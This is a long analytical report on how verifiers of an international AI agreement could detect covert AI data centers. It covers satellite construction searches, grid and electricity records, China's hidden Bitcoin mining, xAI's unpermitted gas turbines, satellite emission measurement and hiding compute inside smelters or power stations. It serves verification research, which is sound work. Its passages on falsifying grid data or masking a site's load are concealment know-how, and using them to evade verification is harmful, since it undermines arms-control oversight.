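1. The program searches a whole region at a resolution of 10 metres. It combines each satellite type's images into one per year, scores every pixel for signs of construction and draws outlines around the high scores. It discards outlines smaller than 7,200 square metres.
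2. It examines the remaining places at 2 metres, using the sharper images as well. It estimates the phase of construction on each date and rejects places where the signs are too weak.

The yearly averages remove the effects of clouds and seasons but delay the result, so this version is better for searching past images than for early warning. The BlackSky model that McVicar and colleagues describe can pick out sites as early as land clearing, but they give only examples, not error rates.

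*WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) gives error rates for the first step, using only free images. The best model had an average F1 score of 43%. The F1 score combines the share of real sites that the model finds with the share of its detections that are real. For example, a model that found 43% of the sites and was right in 43% of its detections would get this score. Scores for individual regions ranged from 0 to 71%. False detections covered 2.5% of the area where there was no heavy construction.

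In an industrial province of 100,000 square kilometres, the same rate would leave 2,500 square kilometres of false alarms to check. The rate might well be lower in open country, since the test regions were city-sized, but none was in China. But the model was tiny by current standards, with two million parameters trained on a single graphics card, and its score gave a new apartment block the same weight as a huge warehouse. A government with newer software and sharper images, looking only for very large sites, should do considerably better. IARPA's program manager still expected that automated search over large areas "won't ever be perfect", and thought it would be valuable for freeing analysts to study the places that matter most.

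The other kind of false alarm is real construction of something other than a data center, and better software will not remove it. SMART counts finding a factory, mall, hospital or apartment block as a success, and has no separate category for data centers. In one area of 400 square kilometres around Dubai, the researchers found more than 250 heavy construction projects between 2014 and 2021. Since the average project lasted about two years, roughly 65 would have been under way at any one time, and a perfect program would have reported all of them.

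The verifier can shorten the list by keeping only large buildings with new substations nearby and removing projects that planning records explain. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), a study of India, discusses research that links changes in images to planning status. However, a government suspected of cheating would be keeping those records itself.

Another approach is to have software interpret the whole sequence of images. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) uses the SMART data, including its building-type labels, to train models to analyse how a site develops. Even a very good model will have difficulty recognising a data center until the generators and cooling plant arrive, usually near the end of the build.

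Radar can help in cloudy regions. Analysts compare the strength and pattern of a radar satellite's echoes from one pass to the next, and new steelwork usually produces strong echoes. In *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery*, Harner, Groener and Pritt (2020) used free images from the European Sentinel-1 satellites, which then covered the world every 12 days. The images were too coarse to show individual machines clearly, so the researchers trained programs to detect vehicles and equipment from the texture of the echoes. They were monitoring a place they had already chosen, so the study is evidence that radar can help confirm activity at a suspected site, but not that it can find unknown sites.

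### Sites finished before the agreement

If a state completes its data center before an agreement starts, the verifier has to look for the construction in archived images and cannot take new ones to fill any gaps.

The free satellite archive goes back far enough to search for the construction of sites this size. Greenwell and colleagues found 21 usable Sentinel-2 images of their test regions for 2016, 813 for 2017 and more than 1,500 for each of the next three years. A systematic search at 10-metre resolution can therefore start from about 2017, five years before Nvidia began selling the H100. Landsat 8 covers earlier years at 30-metre resolution, at which a site the size of Ajman fills about 110 pixels. That is enough to date a new building but not to identify its purpose.

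Sharp images are much less frequent. Goldberg and colleagues give an interval of one to six months between images from the WorldView satellites, which have a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres. Planet's satellites take images daily, but at a resolution of 3 to 5 metres. A six-month gap matters little for a substation or a row of generators, which will still be visible in the next sharp image. But foundations could be laid and roofed over during that gap, and only an image taken before the roof goes on can show them. The Federation of American Scientists study points out that the foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall was built to hold.

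Searching satellite images without software is slow. To create their reference data, Goldberg and colleagues had people look through more than seven and a half years of images, because databases of construction projects were incomplete, unreliable or unavailable. Simple tools can make it faster to examine one place. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026) presents a free program that fetches two Sentinel-2 images, taken a year apart, of the same 6-kilometre-wide square. It uses the program to compare an Amazon site in November 2024 and November 2025. Covering a country the size of China would take about 267,000 squares for every year searched, which is too many for a person to check but reasonable for a computer.

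Searching archived satellite images for new construction will miss a data center inside an existing building, unless the conversion added visible equipment. The search will also turn up many legitimate data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, which predates much of the current building boom. A state could leave one of these off its declaration or fill it with AI chips later, and the images of its construction would show nothing unusual. Partly for this reason, the study favours tracking the chips from the factory while continuing to watch for new construction.

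A verifier can begin this work before there is an agreement by listing the large buildings and substations in the other country. It can then compare the list with the declaration on the day the declaration arrives, and ask for an explanation of any site missing from the declaration.

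## Can the electricity use be hidden in grid data and national statistics?

A data center that satellites miss still has to draw electricity, and several organisations usually record how much. The utility meters the site, the grid operator measures the load at the substation, and a statistics office totals consumption for the country. A covert facility would be invisible in a large country's total but hard to overlook in the substation data, so detection depends heavily on which records the verifier can get.

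### A data center in a national total

A data center drawing a constant 100 MW uses 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh a year, so the site would account for less than 0.01% of the total. A 1,000 MW site, close to the largest in existence, would account for about 0.09%.

The share grows quickly as the territory shrinks. The American total in the table comes from *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), a study by the US government's Energy Information Administration (EIA). The last three totals are round figures for illustration.

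| Electricity use per year | Share of a constant 100 MW | Share of a constant 1,000 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, about 10,000 TWh | 0.009% | 0.09% |
| United States, 3,900 TWh | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| An industrial province, 500 TWh | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| A country using 60 TWh, roughly as much as Greece | 1.5% | 15% |
| A country using 10 TWh | 9% | 88% |

National statistics are too imprecise to reveal a site whose share of national electricity use is as small as those given for China. Parshall puts transmission losses at a few percent. In a system the size of China's, each percentage point is 100 TWh, as much as 114 sites of 100 MW would use in a year. If the statistics office revised its annual total by 0.1%, the change would exceed the consumption of a 1,000 MW site. Demand growth of 5% in a year would equal the consumption of 57 such sites.

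The US government has had trouble measuring the electricity use of even a legal industry. In 2024, the EIA estimated that American bitcoin mining used between 25 and 91 TWh a year. The 66 TWh difference would run seven 1,000 MW data centers for a year.

A large state therefore does not need to falsify its national total. It could publish a true figure that includes the covert facility, because the total does not list individual customers. It would have to falsify more detailed records, such as the figures for one industry, province or substation.

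Whether a province's statistics can hide a data center depends on the size of the site. A province that uses 500 TWh a year has an average load of 57,000 MW, and losses of 3% would average about 1,700 MW. If the state left a 100 MW site out of the province's consumption figures, the missing electricity would look like extra losses, and a verifier would have to know the true losses to within about 6% to notice. A 1,000 MW site would raise the apparent losses by more than half, which would be much harder to explain. The state could instead list the electricity under another customer's name, and the verifier would then have to check that customer. In a country that used only 10 TWh a year, a 1,000 MW site would nearly double demand and require new power plants or large imports.

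Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. They propose applying the same principle to data centers. But a new 1,000 MW site would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to one year's growth in China's electricity use, and a comparison of growth rates could not separate that from ordinary variation.

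### Why a substation shows more

A distribution substation typically serves several neighbourhoods and carries 10 to 100 MW, according to Parshall. A typical line leaving it carries about 6.5 MW at its peak. A 100 MW data center therefore uses as much power as one of the largest of these substations carries, or about 15 of the lines at their peak. Anyone with the local readings would see that a very large load had been connected.

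The daily pattern of electricity use would show what kind of customer was using the power. Suppose a town uses 100 MW during the day and 50 MW at night. If a data center with a constant load of 100 MW opens nearby, the town's substation has to supply 200 MW during the day and 150 MW at night, triple the previous night-time load.

Engineers describe this pattern with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak demand. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a data center in constant use comes close to 1. Parshall looked for buildings with an average load of at least 50 kW and a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Only 6 of 796 buildings with real meter readings qualified, and fewer than ten qualified of the 492,000 in a model of the American building stock.

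Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about identifying data centers this way. They list many other customers with continuous loads. At 10 MW these include smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses, and at 1 MW they include hotels, cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration. But they do not count how many of these customers have a truly flat profile, and Parshall's figures suggest that few ordinary buildings do. A data center could more easily pass for heavy industry, since many plants run day and night. But Parshall finds only about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 MW or more, so a verifier who had the readings could account for each one.

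### Power swings and distortion

Training can also make a site's power demand fall and rise in a distinctive rhythm, several times a minute or faster, because thousands of chips compute at full power and then pause together to exchange results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes three typical patterns: short dips while the chips wait for data, bursts of computing separated by brief idle intervals, and a sustained square wave. Smaller fluctuations, 5 to 30 times a second, can occur during the high-power phase.

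Utilities have recorded such rhythms on real grids. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of precisely timed measurements by Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia. Dominion recorded a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one swing every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for grid instability but which came from the working rhythm of computers. Dominion also traced an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz to an area with many data centers, but needed the owner of one facility to confirm that the cause was the equipment that protects the computers from power cuts.

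According to Parshall, a 2026 study by Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that changes in power draw at a facility's meter can show whether it is training a model or running a finished one (inference). Parshall reports making the same distinction from the power lines that supply the site. Satellite images cannot show this difference.

Distortion of the current is weaker evidence. The current in a power line should follow a smooth wave of 50 or 60 cycles a second, but electronic equipment adds currents at other frequencies, called harmonics when they are exact multiples of the main frequency. Large data centers can produce harmonics, but so can variable-speed motors and many other electronic loads, and the power supplies in servers contain circuits that reduce them. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report a more unusual distortion in a Meta data center, where the interaction between the power supplies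 and the building's wiring produced components at 49 and 71 Hz, 11 Hz either side of the American grid frequency.

A verifier would have little to compare such recordings with. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulation studies of these effects use load profiles that are synthetic or calculated from computing logs. According to one of those studies, only the owners' private data could confirm what the load at real sites looks like. Other industries' power use can also resemble that of AI training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a reliability official in Texas who compared AI data centers to steel mills because both have "very fast, very large ramps".

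Operators can smooth out the swings, and many have legitimate reasons to do so. Southern Company, an American utility, limits the swings of a large site to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) proposes using energy storage to absorb the swings. A site without visible swings could therefore still be training a model. But storage cannot reduce the site's average consumption, and it flattens the load, which makes the unusual daily profile clearer.

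Faults on the grid can expose a data center too. When the voltage dips, many sites switch to their own backup power, and the grid suddenly loses a large load. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a fault in July 2024 that caused about 1,500 MW of data centers in Northern Virginia to disconnect, and another in July 2026 that disconnected about 3,800 MW. They say networks of frequency sensors can detect such losses. A sensor plugged into an ordinary wall socket, even inside an embassy, can measure the frequency because it is nearly the same throughout a connected grid.

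This method would work best in a small country. In Ireland, data center disconnections have changed the grid frequency at about 0.26 Hz per second. Losing a single 100 MW site would have a far smaller effect on China's grid, and the frequency alone would not show what had disconnected. Bitcoin mines also react to faults. The Texas grid operator has analysed 32 events of 100 MW or more since January 2023, and 28 involved cryptocurrency mining.

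| Measurement | What it can show | What the verifier needs | What looks similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National and provincial totals | A site that is large compared with the territory's total use | Published statistics | Losses, revisions, ordinary growth |
| Load at a meter or substation | The size of the site and its flat daily profile | Cooperation from the utility, or espionage | Smelters, chip factories, chemical plants, bitcoin mines |
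| Fast recordings near the site | The rhythm of training, and distortion of the current | The utility's instruments, or a sensor on or close to the line | Steel mills, bitcoin mines, other data centers |
| Grid frequency | The sudden loss of a very large load | A sensor anywhere on the same grid | Any large customer that disconnects |

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mines run specialised computers around the clock, so they draw much the same steady load as a data center. China had more mining than any other country when it banned it in June 2021. The years since have been a natural experiment in how well outsiders can track a large electrical load that its owners want to hide.

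The best-known data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). China's reported share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.29% in September. In January 2022 it was 21.11%, second only to the United States.

Both the fall and the return were too sudden to be real. The Cambridge researchers get their locations from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computers and share the rewards. The pools infer each member's location from its internet connection, not from measurements of electricity use, so a miner can appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network (VPN) or a similar service. The researchers saw signs of this in Germany and Ireland, which had 3.06% and 1.97% of reported mining but no known mines of significant size. They concluded that many Chinese miners had probably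 never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign connections for two months until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

China's hidden load was roughly 14 to 51 TWh a year, or an average of 1,600 to 5,800 MW. This estimate multiplies China's share in January 2022 by the world's total consumption for 2023, which was between 67 and 240 TWh. The EIA uses the same method to estimate American consumption. A country can therefore have thousands of megawatts of illegal computing while outside researchers believe, for a while, that it has none. But the Cambridge researchers describe scattered, small-scale operations, some of them with electricity from outside the public grid. The case shows how much computing can be hidden across many small sites, but it is much weaker evidence that a single 100 MW site could be hidden.

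Estimates of China's share of world Bitcoin mining still differ. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (November 2025) gave one estimate of 14% and another of 15% to 20%. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of miners that did not place China among the top five countries. However, the survey covered only about 48% of the network, and people who run illegal mines have little reason to answer surveys.

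Equipment sales provided a check that did not depend on internet addresses. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Reuters. A verifier looking for AI data centers could use chip sales in the same way, but could not tell from sales figures where the chips are.

Researchers did no better at measuring a sudden change. In December 2025, *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported that a government inspection had taken up to 100 exahashes per second offline (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle). Three days later, *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) put the reduction at about 20 exahashes per second, which would be around 260 MW at the same efficiency. Neither source could check Xinjiang directly, because mining data have no regional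 breakdown within China (TheEnergyMag, *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China*, 2025).

Bitcoin mining is also unusually easy to track, because anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. Researchers therefore start with an estimate of how much mining there is and only have to work out where it happens. A covert AI data center would not publish comparable data.

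### How governments and utilities find miners

When the EIA tried to list American cryptocurrency mines in 2024, it found 137. Its analysts found them through trade publications, company accounts, news articles, internet searches and letters from mining companies to members of Congress, not by looking for flat loads in grid data. They could establish the maximum power of only 101 sites, which totaled 10,275 MW, or about 100 MW each on average. They had both a location and a capacity for 52 of the sites.

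The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found cryptocurrency mining sites of about 100 MW mainly by reading about them, even though the country has open records and no reason to hide the industry. Press articles and company reports led its analysts to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, and electricity data then showed that generation there had risen sharply from 2021, when the miners arrived. The EIA planned a compulsory survey to get better figures but has since discontinued it.

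Utilities have an advantage over a statistics agency because they can read their own meters. According to Parshall, Malaysia's national utility, TNB, used smart meters to detect 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, or about 25 per raid. At the roughly 3 kW per machine that Harper's figures imply, the average raid shut down about 80 kW, less than a thousandth of the load of a 100 MW data center.

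Parshall gives examples from other countries:

- In Russia, a flat that uses more than 30% to 40% of its apartment building's electricity gets a visit from an inspector.
- In Chelan County, Washington, the utility looked for homes with sustained jumps in consumption and found unauthorised mines.
- In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, the communications authority searched for mines after the ban and reported a total consumption of 260,000 kWh a day, an average of only 11 MW.

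Thieves who bypass the meter are harder to find, but utilities can detect the missing electricity. Engineers measure the electricity entering a line, then subtract the amount recorded by customers' meters and the expected losses. If any is unaccounted for, somebody is probably stealing it. BC Hydro, a Canadian utility, used this method, called energy balancing, against illegal cannabis farms. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 of these farms at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kW. Together they stole about 850 GWh a year, about as much as a 97 MW data center would use. BC Hydro reduced the theft by more than 80% using about 9,000 measuring devices.

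### When the state controls the grid

Miners who steal electricity cost the utility money and leave a gap in its accounts, which gives it a reason to search and a way to detect them. A state's covert facility would probably have a working meter and pay its bills, so it would leave no such gap, and the government could order the grid operator not to ask questions. Parshall states that the method applies to the domestic case, in which the inspector can trust measurements from the grid and from customers' meters. A foreign verifier would initially have no trusted measurements from either source.

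China's miners also differ from a covert government facility because the central government was trying to stop them. Reuters reports that some local governments had more electricity and computing capacity than they could use, which helped mining recover. It is unclear how many mines the authorities failed to find and how many they chose to ignore. A government hiding its own data center would control both the records and the inspectors, so it could hide the facility more easily than any miner could hide a mine.

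Still, the grid operator has to know about the load, because its engineers need true figures to schedule enough generation and set the equipment that protects the line. A government could give outsiders false figures, but the people who run the grid would have access to the real ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could obtain grid data through espionage or measure activity on the grid with its own devices. For a 100 MW site, even a few days of substation readings could be enough to show a large, flat load that the state had not explained.

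A magnetic field sensor outside the fence could help confirm a suspicion about a site, but it would be a poor tool for finding sites nobody suspects. The current in a power line creates a magnetic field that a sensor can measure from a short distance. Farther away, the fields of the line's three conductors largely cancel each other out, so the sensor would have to be near the right line. A buried cable would be even harder to measure because its conductors are close together.

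Satellite images can help check the published figures. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect unilateral methods to reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in power infrastructure. If a new substation can supply 200 MW and the published figures for the district show no new customer, the verifier knows which site to ask about.

An agreement could also give the verifier access to the data, such as substation readings, but the state could alter the readings before sharing them. Energy balancing would make that harder, because the readings have to add up at every level of the grid. If the state removed 100 MW from one substation's figures, it would have to remove roughly the same amount from the figures for the line that supplied it and for the power plants or regional connections further up, or assign the load to another customer. Sealed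 meters belonging to the inspectorate at some of those points would limit the state's ability to make these changes.

The main obstacle to monitoring substations would be political, since the meter readings would also reveal the activity of military bases and weapons factories. Accuracy would be a smaller problem. The best billing meters are accurate to 0.1%, or about 1 MW at a substation carrying 1,000 MW. Parshall counts roughly 60,000 distribution substations in the United States, but a verifier interested only in sites of 100 MW could concentrate on the far fewer places that can supply that much power. Substation readings would still miss a site that generated its own electricity and never connected to the public grid.

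## Could its own power plant or a factory next door cover for it?

A state could keep a covert data center out of the public grid's records by building a power plant just for it. It could also put the data center beside a factory or power station that already handles hundreds of megawatts, so that the grid connection looks ordinary. But a dedicated plant usually needs fuel and produces exhaust, and a factory that gives up electricity to the data center makes less of its own product.

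### Six ways to supply 100 MW

The table gives rough figures for 100 MW of electricity around the clock, excluding spare units. A data center with 100 MW of IT power would need 20% to 40% more electricity than this. The calculations assume that gas turbines turn 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, fuel cells 55%, a coal plant 38% and a small reactor 33%. Solar panels average a quarter of their rated output.

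| Supply | Equipment and land | Fuel or water | Emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas turbines | 4 to 9 trailer-mounted units on up to 9 hectares | 690,000 cubic metres of gas a day | 58 tonnes of CO2 an hour, plus nitrogen oxides |
| Fuel cells | Rows of container-sized cabinets | 440,000 cubic metres of gas a day | 37 tonnes of CO2 an hour, almost no nitrogen oxides |
| Coal | Boiler house, tall stack, coal yard, cooling plant | 900 tonnes of coal a day | 90 tonnes of CO2 an hour, plus nitrogen oxides |
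| Hydropower | Dam or intake, large pipes, turbine hall | 113 cubic metres of water a second, falling 100 metres | None from a stack |
| Solar with batteries | 8 square kilometres of panels, several hundred battery containers | None | None |
| Small reactor | Reactor building, cooling plant, guarded perimeter | Occasional refuelling | No combustion gases |

The solar farm would cover about 80 times the area of the 100 MW data center site in Ajman. It would be easy to see in free satellite images, and would look odd at that size without a line to the grid. An existing hydropower dam would be less conspicuous, but the grid would lose its output. A reactor would attract inspectors in most countries, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors civil reactors in states without nuclear weapons.

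Gas is the most realistic choice for a project that needs power quickly. *A different set of rules*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight, cites an estimate that gas supplies about 75% of the power built specially for American data centers. The gas normally arrives by pipeline. Without one, 100 MW of turbines would need about 25 tanker loads of liquefied gas a day.

Any plant that uses fuel also adds to the heat. Turbines supplying 100 MW waste another 186 MW, mostly in hot exhaust, so the whole site releases nearly three times as much heat as the data center alone.

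### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the best-documented case of a company using dedicated generators to power its data centers. The company wasn't hiding the data centers, but outsiders repeatedly found more turbines than it had acknowledged.

The first Colossus site in Memphis began operating in June 2024. In January 2025, xAI applied for permits for 15 turbines. Three months later, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...* (2025) reported that aerial photographs showed 35 turbines, which had a combined capacity of 422 MW and no permits. Aerial thermal images, also commissioned by the center, showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*, which suggests that those 33 were running.

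An environmental consultant for xAI, quoted by Willison in *'How come I can't breathe?'*, replied that temporary turbines need no permit for up to 364 days. County officials also said the turbines needed no permit, but in July 2025 they issued permits for 15 of them. xAI removed the others after lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice of a lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI's Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*.

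For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about 1.5 km from the data center, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, the state regulator told the company that the turbines would be exempt (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The regulator considered them mobile and temporary because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

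In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reiterated that such turbines need permits. Almost two weeks later, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven and found 15 of the 27 turbines running. Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that the EPA rule had not changed the exemption, and the EPA said permits were a matter for state or local authorities.

The number of turbines kept rising. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59 without federal permits, based on communications between regulators and the company's representatives. xAI had acknowledged 27 in January and still argued that it needed no permits (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). By August there were 69, with a total capacity of 1,771 MW. The company expected to take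 a year to remove them all (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*).

On 30 October a federal judge rejected the argument that the turbines were exempt as mobile sources, and allowed the NAACP's lawsuit to continue. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that, as of 20 October, the court had not made a final ruling on whether xAI broke the law.

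A foreign verifier wouldn't have regulators' emails, but it could count the turbines from above, and the power plant can provide evidence about the data center it supplies. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI estimated 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2, based partly on images in which the turbines looked connected and the battery plant looked complete.

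### What satellites can measure in the exhaust

Some satellites can measure gases in the air from sunlight reflected off the ground. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the amount of light missing at those wavelengths indicates how much of the gas is present. The table compares the smallest emissions researchers expect to detect with those of a 100 MW gas plant.

| Gas and instrument | Width of one pixel | Smallest detectable source | 100 MW gas plant |
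| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen dioxide, TEMPO | 2 to 4.5 km | About 100 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, using months of data | 46 to 93 kg an hour without controls, about 4 kg with them |
| CO2, Tanager-1 | 30 m | 10 to 19 tonnes an hour | 37 to 58 tonnes an hour |
| CO2, coarser satellites | Several km | About 1,600 tonnes an hour | 37 to 58 tonnes an hour |
| Methane, Tanager-1 | 30 m | 64 to 126 kg an hour | Leaks only |

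Nitrogen dioxide forms when fuel burns at high temperature. TEMPO, a NASA instrument, measures it every daylight hour over the contiguous United States. TROPOMI, a European instrument with pixels of about 3.5 by 5.5 km, covers the whole world.

In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO to measure NOx from the Southaven turbines. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged two weeks of images, and subtracted the pattern seen before the turbines arrived. They then tested the method on seven power plants that report their own emissions. It underestimated those emissions by a factor of 1.78, so they scaled up their results for Southaven. They first detected the turbines' emissions in December 2025, at 530 kg of NOx an hour. The average after February 2026 was 870 kg an hour.

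Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a blind search in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center...*. They looked for unusual increases across the contiguous United States without assuming where the sources were. Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells for August and September 2026. But few gas plants would stand out this much. By then the turbines had well over 1,500 MW of capacity, and most lacked selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. The increase had stayed small while capacity was below 700 MW.

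A 100 MW plant would probably escape detection by this method even without SCR. Qiang and colleagues estimate that turbines without SCR emit 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, while Gauld and colleagues estimate 0.93 kg. At those rates the plant would emit 46 to 93 kg an hour, and even the higher figure is just below the detection limit. SCR makes detection much harder. The 41 permanent turbines planned for Southaven will have a capacity of about 1,240 MW, but their permit allows only 47 kg an hour in total, which Gauld and colleagues say TEMPO could not detect.

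The two studies' emissions estimates also differ. Qiang and colleagues calculate 216 kg an hour for April to July from the number and type of turbines, about a quarter of Gauld and colleagues' average for a similar period. Both studies show that a large new source had appeared, but a verifier could not use nitrogen dioxide alone to work out how much power the turbines were producing.

It can also be hard to tell which plant a signal comes from, because one pixel can contain several. An older gas power station stands 1.5 km from the Southaven turbines. The researchers could rule it out because it reports its emissions hourly, but a state with a covert facility could withhold or falsify such data.

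*Improved catalog of NOx point source emissions (version 2)* (Beirle, Borger and colleagues, 2023) is the best global survey for places outside North America. It lists 1,139 sources that a program found in TROPOMI data from May 2018 to November 2021. Most matched power plants, and others matched cement works, metal smelters or cities. The researchers' list of known fuel-burning plants of 100 MW or more had 4,741 entries, so many plants of that size do not appear as separate sources. In Indonesia, clouds often leave gaps in the data, according to CREA (2026), a research group that maps emissions there.

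CO2 is more useful for finding a 100 MW plant, because SCR doesn't remove it and fuel cells emit it too. The satellite Tanager-1, launched in August 2024, has pixels small enough to trace a plume to one facility. In *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system*, Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025) predict that the satellite can detect CO2 emissions as low as 10 to 19 tonnes an hour in good light and a gentle wind. The turbines in the first table would emit at least three times that. Carbon Mapper, the organisation that analyses the satellite's data, reports that one image of Bahrain from April 2025 shows plumes from two gas-fired power plants.

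Tanager-1 can image 250,000 square kilometres a day on average. Covering China once would take about 38 days if the satellite did nothing else and clouds never interfered. A verifier would do better to point it at places where other evidence suggested a hidden power plant. Its detection limit applies to a concentrated source, so exhaust spread across many small units would be harder to see.

Methane is weaker evidence because it comes from leaks. A 100 MW turbine plant burns about 20 tonnes of gas an hour and would have to leak 0.3% to 0.6% of that for Tanager-1 to detect it. Even then, the leak would only show that the site had gas equipment, not that it was generating electricity.

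Records of the fuel supply may reveal more than the exhaust. American pipeline companies file their capacity contracts with federal regulators. In these contracts, Qiang and colleagues found that the capacity reserved for Southaven rose on 7 May 2026, the same month the turbines reached 1,500 MW. A covert plant's contracts would be secret, but if its gas was imported, a foreign supplier might notice the extra demand.

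A dedicated power plant hides the data center from monitoring of the public grid but adds machinery, a fuel supply and more heat. Gas turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions, could avoid detection by satellites that measure nitrogen dioxide, but they would still emit CO2.

### A data center inside an aluminium smelter

Suppose an aluminium smelter draws a constant 500 MW and diverts 100 MW of it to a data center inside its fence. That would support 71 to 83 MW of IT power, or roughly 84,000 to 98,000 H100e on recent chips. The table uses typical industry figures. Making a tonne of aluminium takes 14 MWh of electricity and 1.9 tonnes of alumina (refined ore), and the smelting process releases 1.5 tonnes of CO2. About 45% of the electricity's energy ends up in the metal, and the rest becomes heat.

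| | Smelter alone | Smelter and data center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity drawn | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Aluminium produced a year | 313,000 tonnes | 250,000 tonnes |
| Site's electricity per tonne of aluminium | 14 MWh | 17.5 MWh |
| Alumina delivered a year | 600,000 tonnes | 480,000 tonnes |
| CO2 from smelting | 54 tonnes an hour | 43 tonnes an hour |
| Heat released | 275 MW | 320 MW |

The smelter hides the electricity very well. It already has a large substation and a steady load day and night, so the data center needs no new high-voltage line and adds nothing to the grid operator's figures. Any power station supplying the smelter burns as much fuel as before. The smelter's own CO2 emissions fall by about 11 tonnes an hour, but they are spread along the roofs of long halls, so a satellite would be unlikely to detect the drop.

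The smelter's output is harder to explain. If the state reports production and electricity use truthfully, the site appears to use 25% more electricity per tonne than before. If it overstates production, it has to explain why nobody bought 63,000 tonnes of the aluminium it reports each year, or delivered the 120,000 tonnes of alumina needed to make it. If it understates electricity use, 100 MW is missing from the grid's accounts. Smelters cut production when prices are low, so a fall in output would not be suspicious by itself, but their power use normally falls too.

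This check works less well for smaller data centers. If the smelter diverted only 25 MW to one, its apparent consumption would rise to 14.7 MWh per tonne, which older equipment could also explain. Those 25 MW would still power more than 20,000 H100e.

The site releases 45 MW more heat than before, and 100 MW of the total now leaves through the data center's cooling equipment. Removing that 100 MW would take about 50 air-cooled chillers the size of those at Colossus 2, which would look out of place at a smelter. The state would also have to put up a large new building or convert an old one.

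### Steelworks, refineries and power stations

A steelworks that melts scrap in electric furnaces uses around 0.45 MWh per tonne, so diverting 100 MW to a data center would cut its output by nearly 2 million tonnes a year. That would be much harder to conceal than a smelter's lost aluminium. But the furnaces' own power swings could mask those from AI training.

Refineries already have cooling towers, furnaces and many exhaust stacks, so extra cooling equipment or a few gas turbines would attract less attention there. Satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide have an uncertainty of 25% to 60%, according to CREA. At a large refinery, the few kilograms an hour emitted by turbines with SCR would fall within that uncertainty.

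A power station would probably provide the best cover. It already has a substation and cooling equipment, and unlike a factory, it has no other product whose output would fall if power went to the data center. A 500 MW coal station gives off about 800 MW of waste heat, so a 100 MW data center would add only an eighth to that. If the station supplied the data center directly, its generation and emissions would stay the same, but its sales to the grid would fall by 20%.

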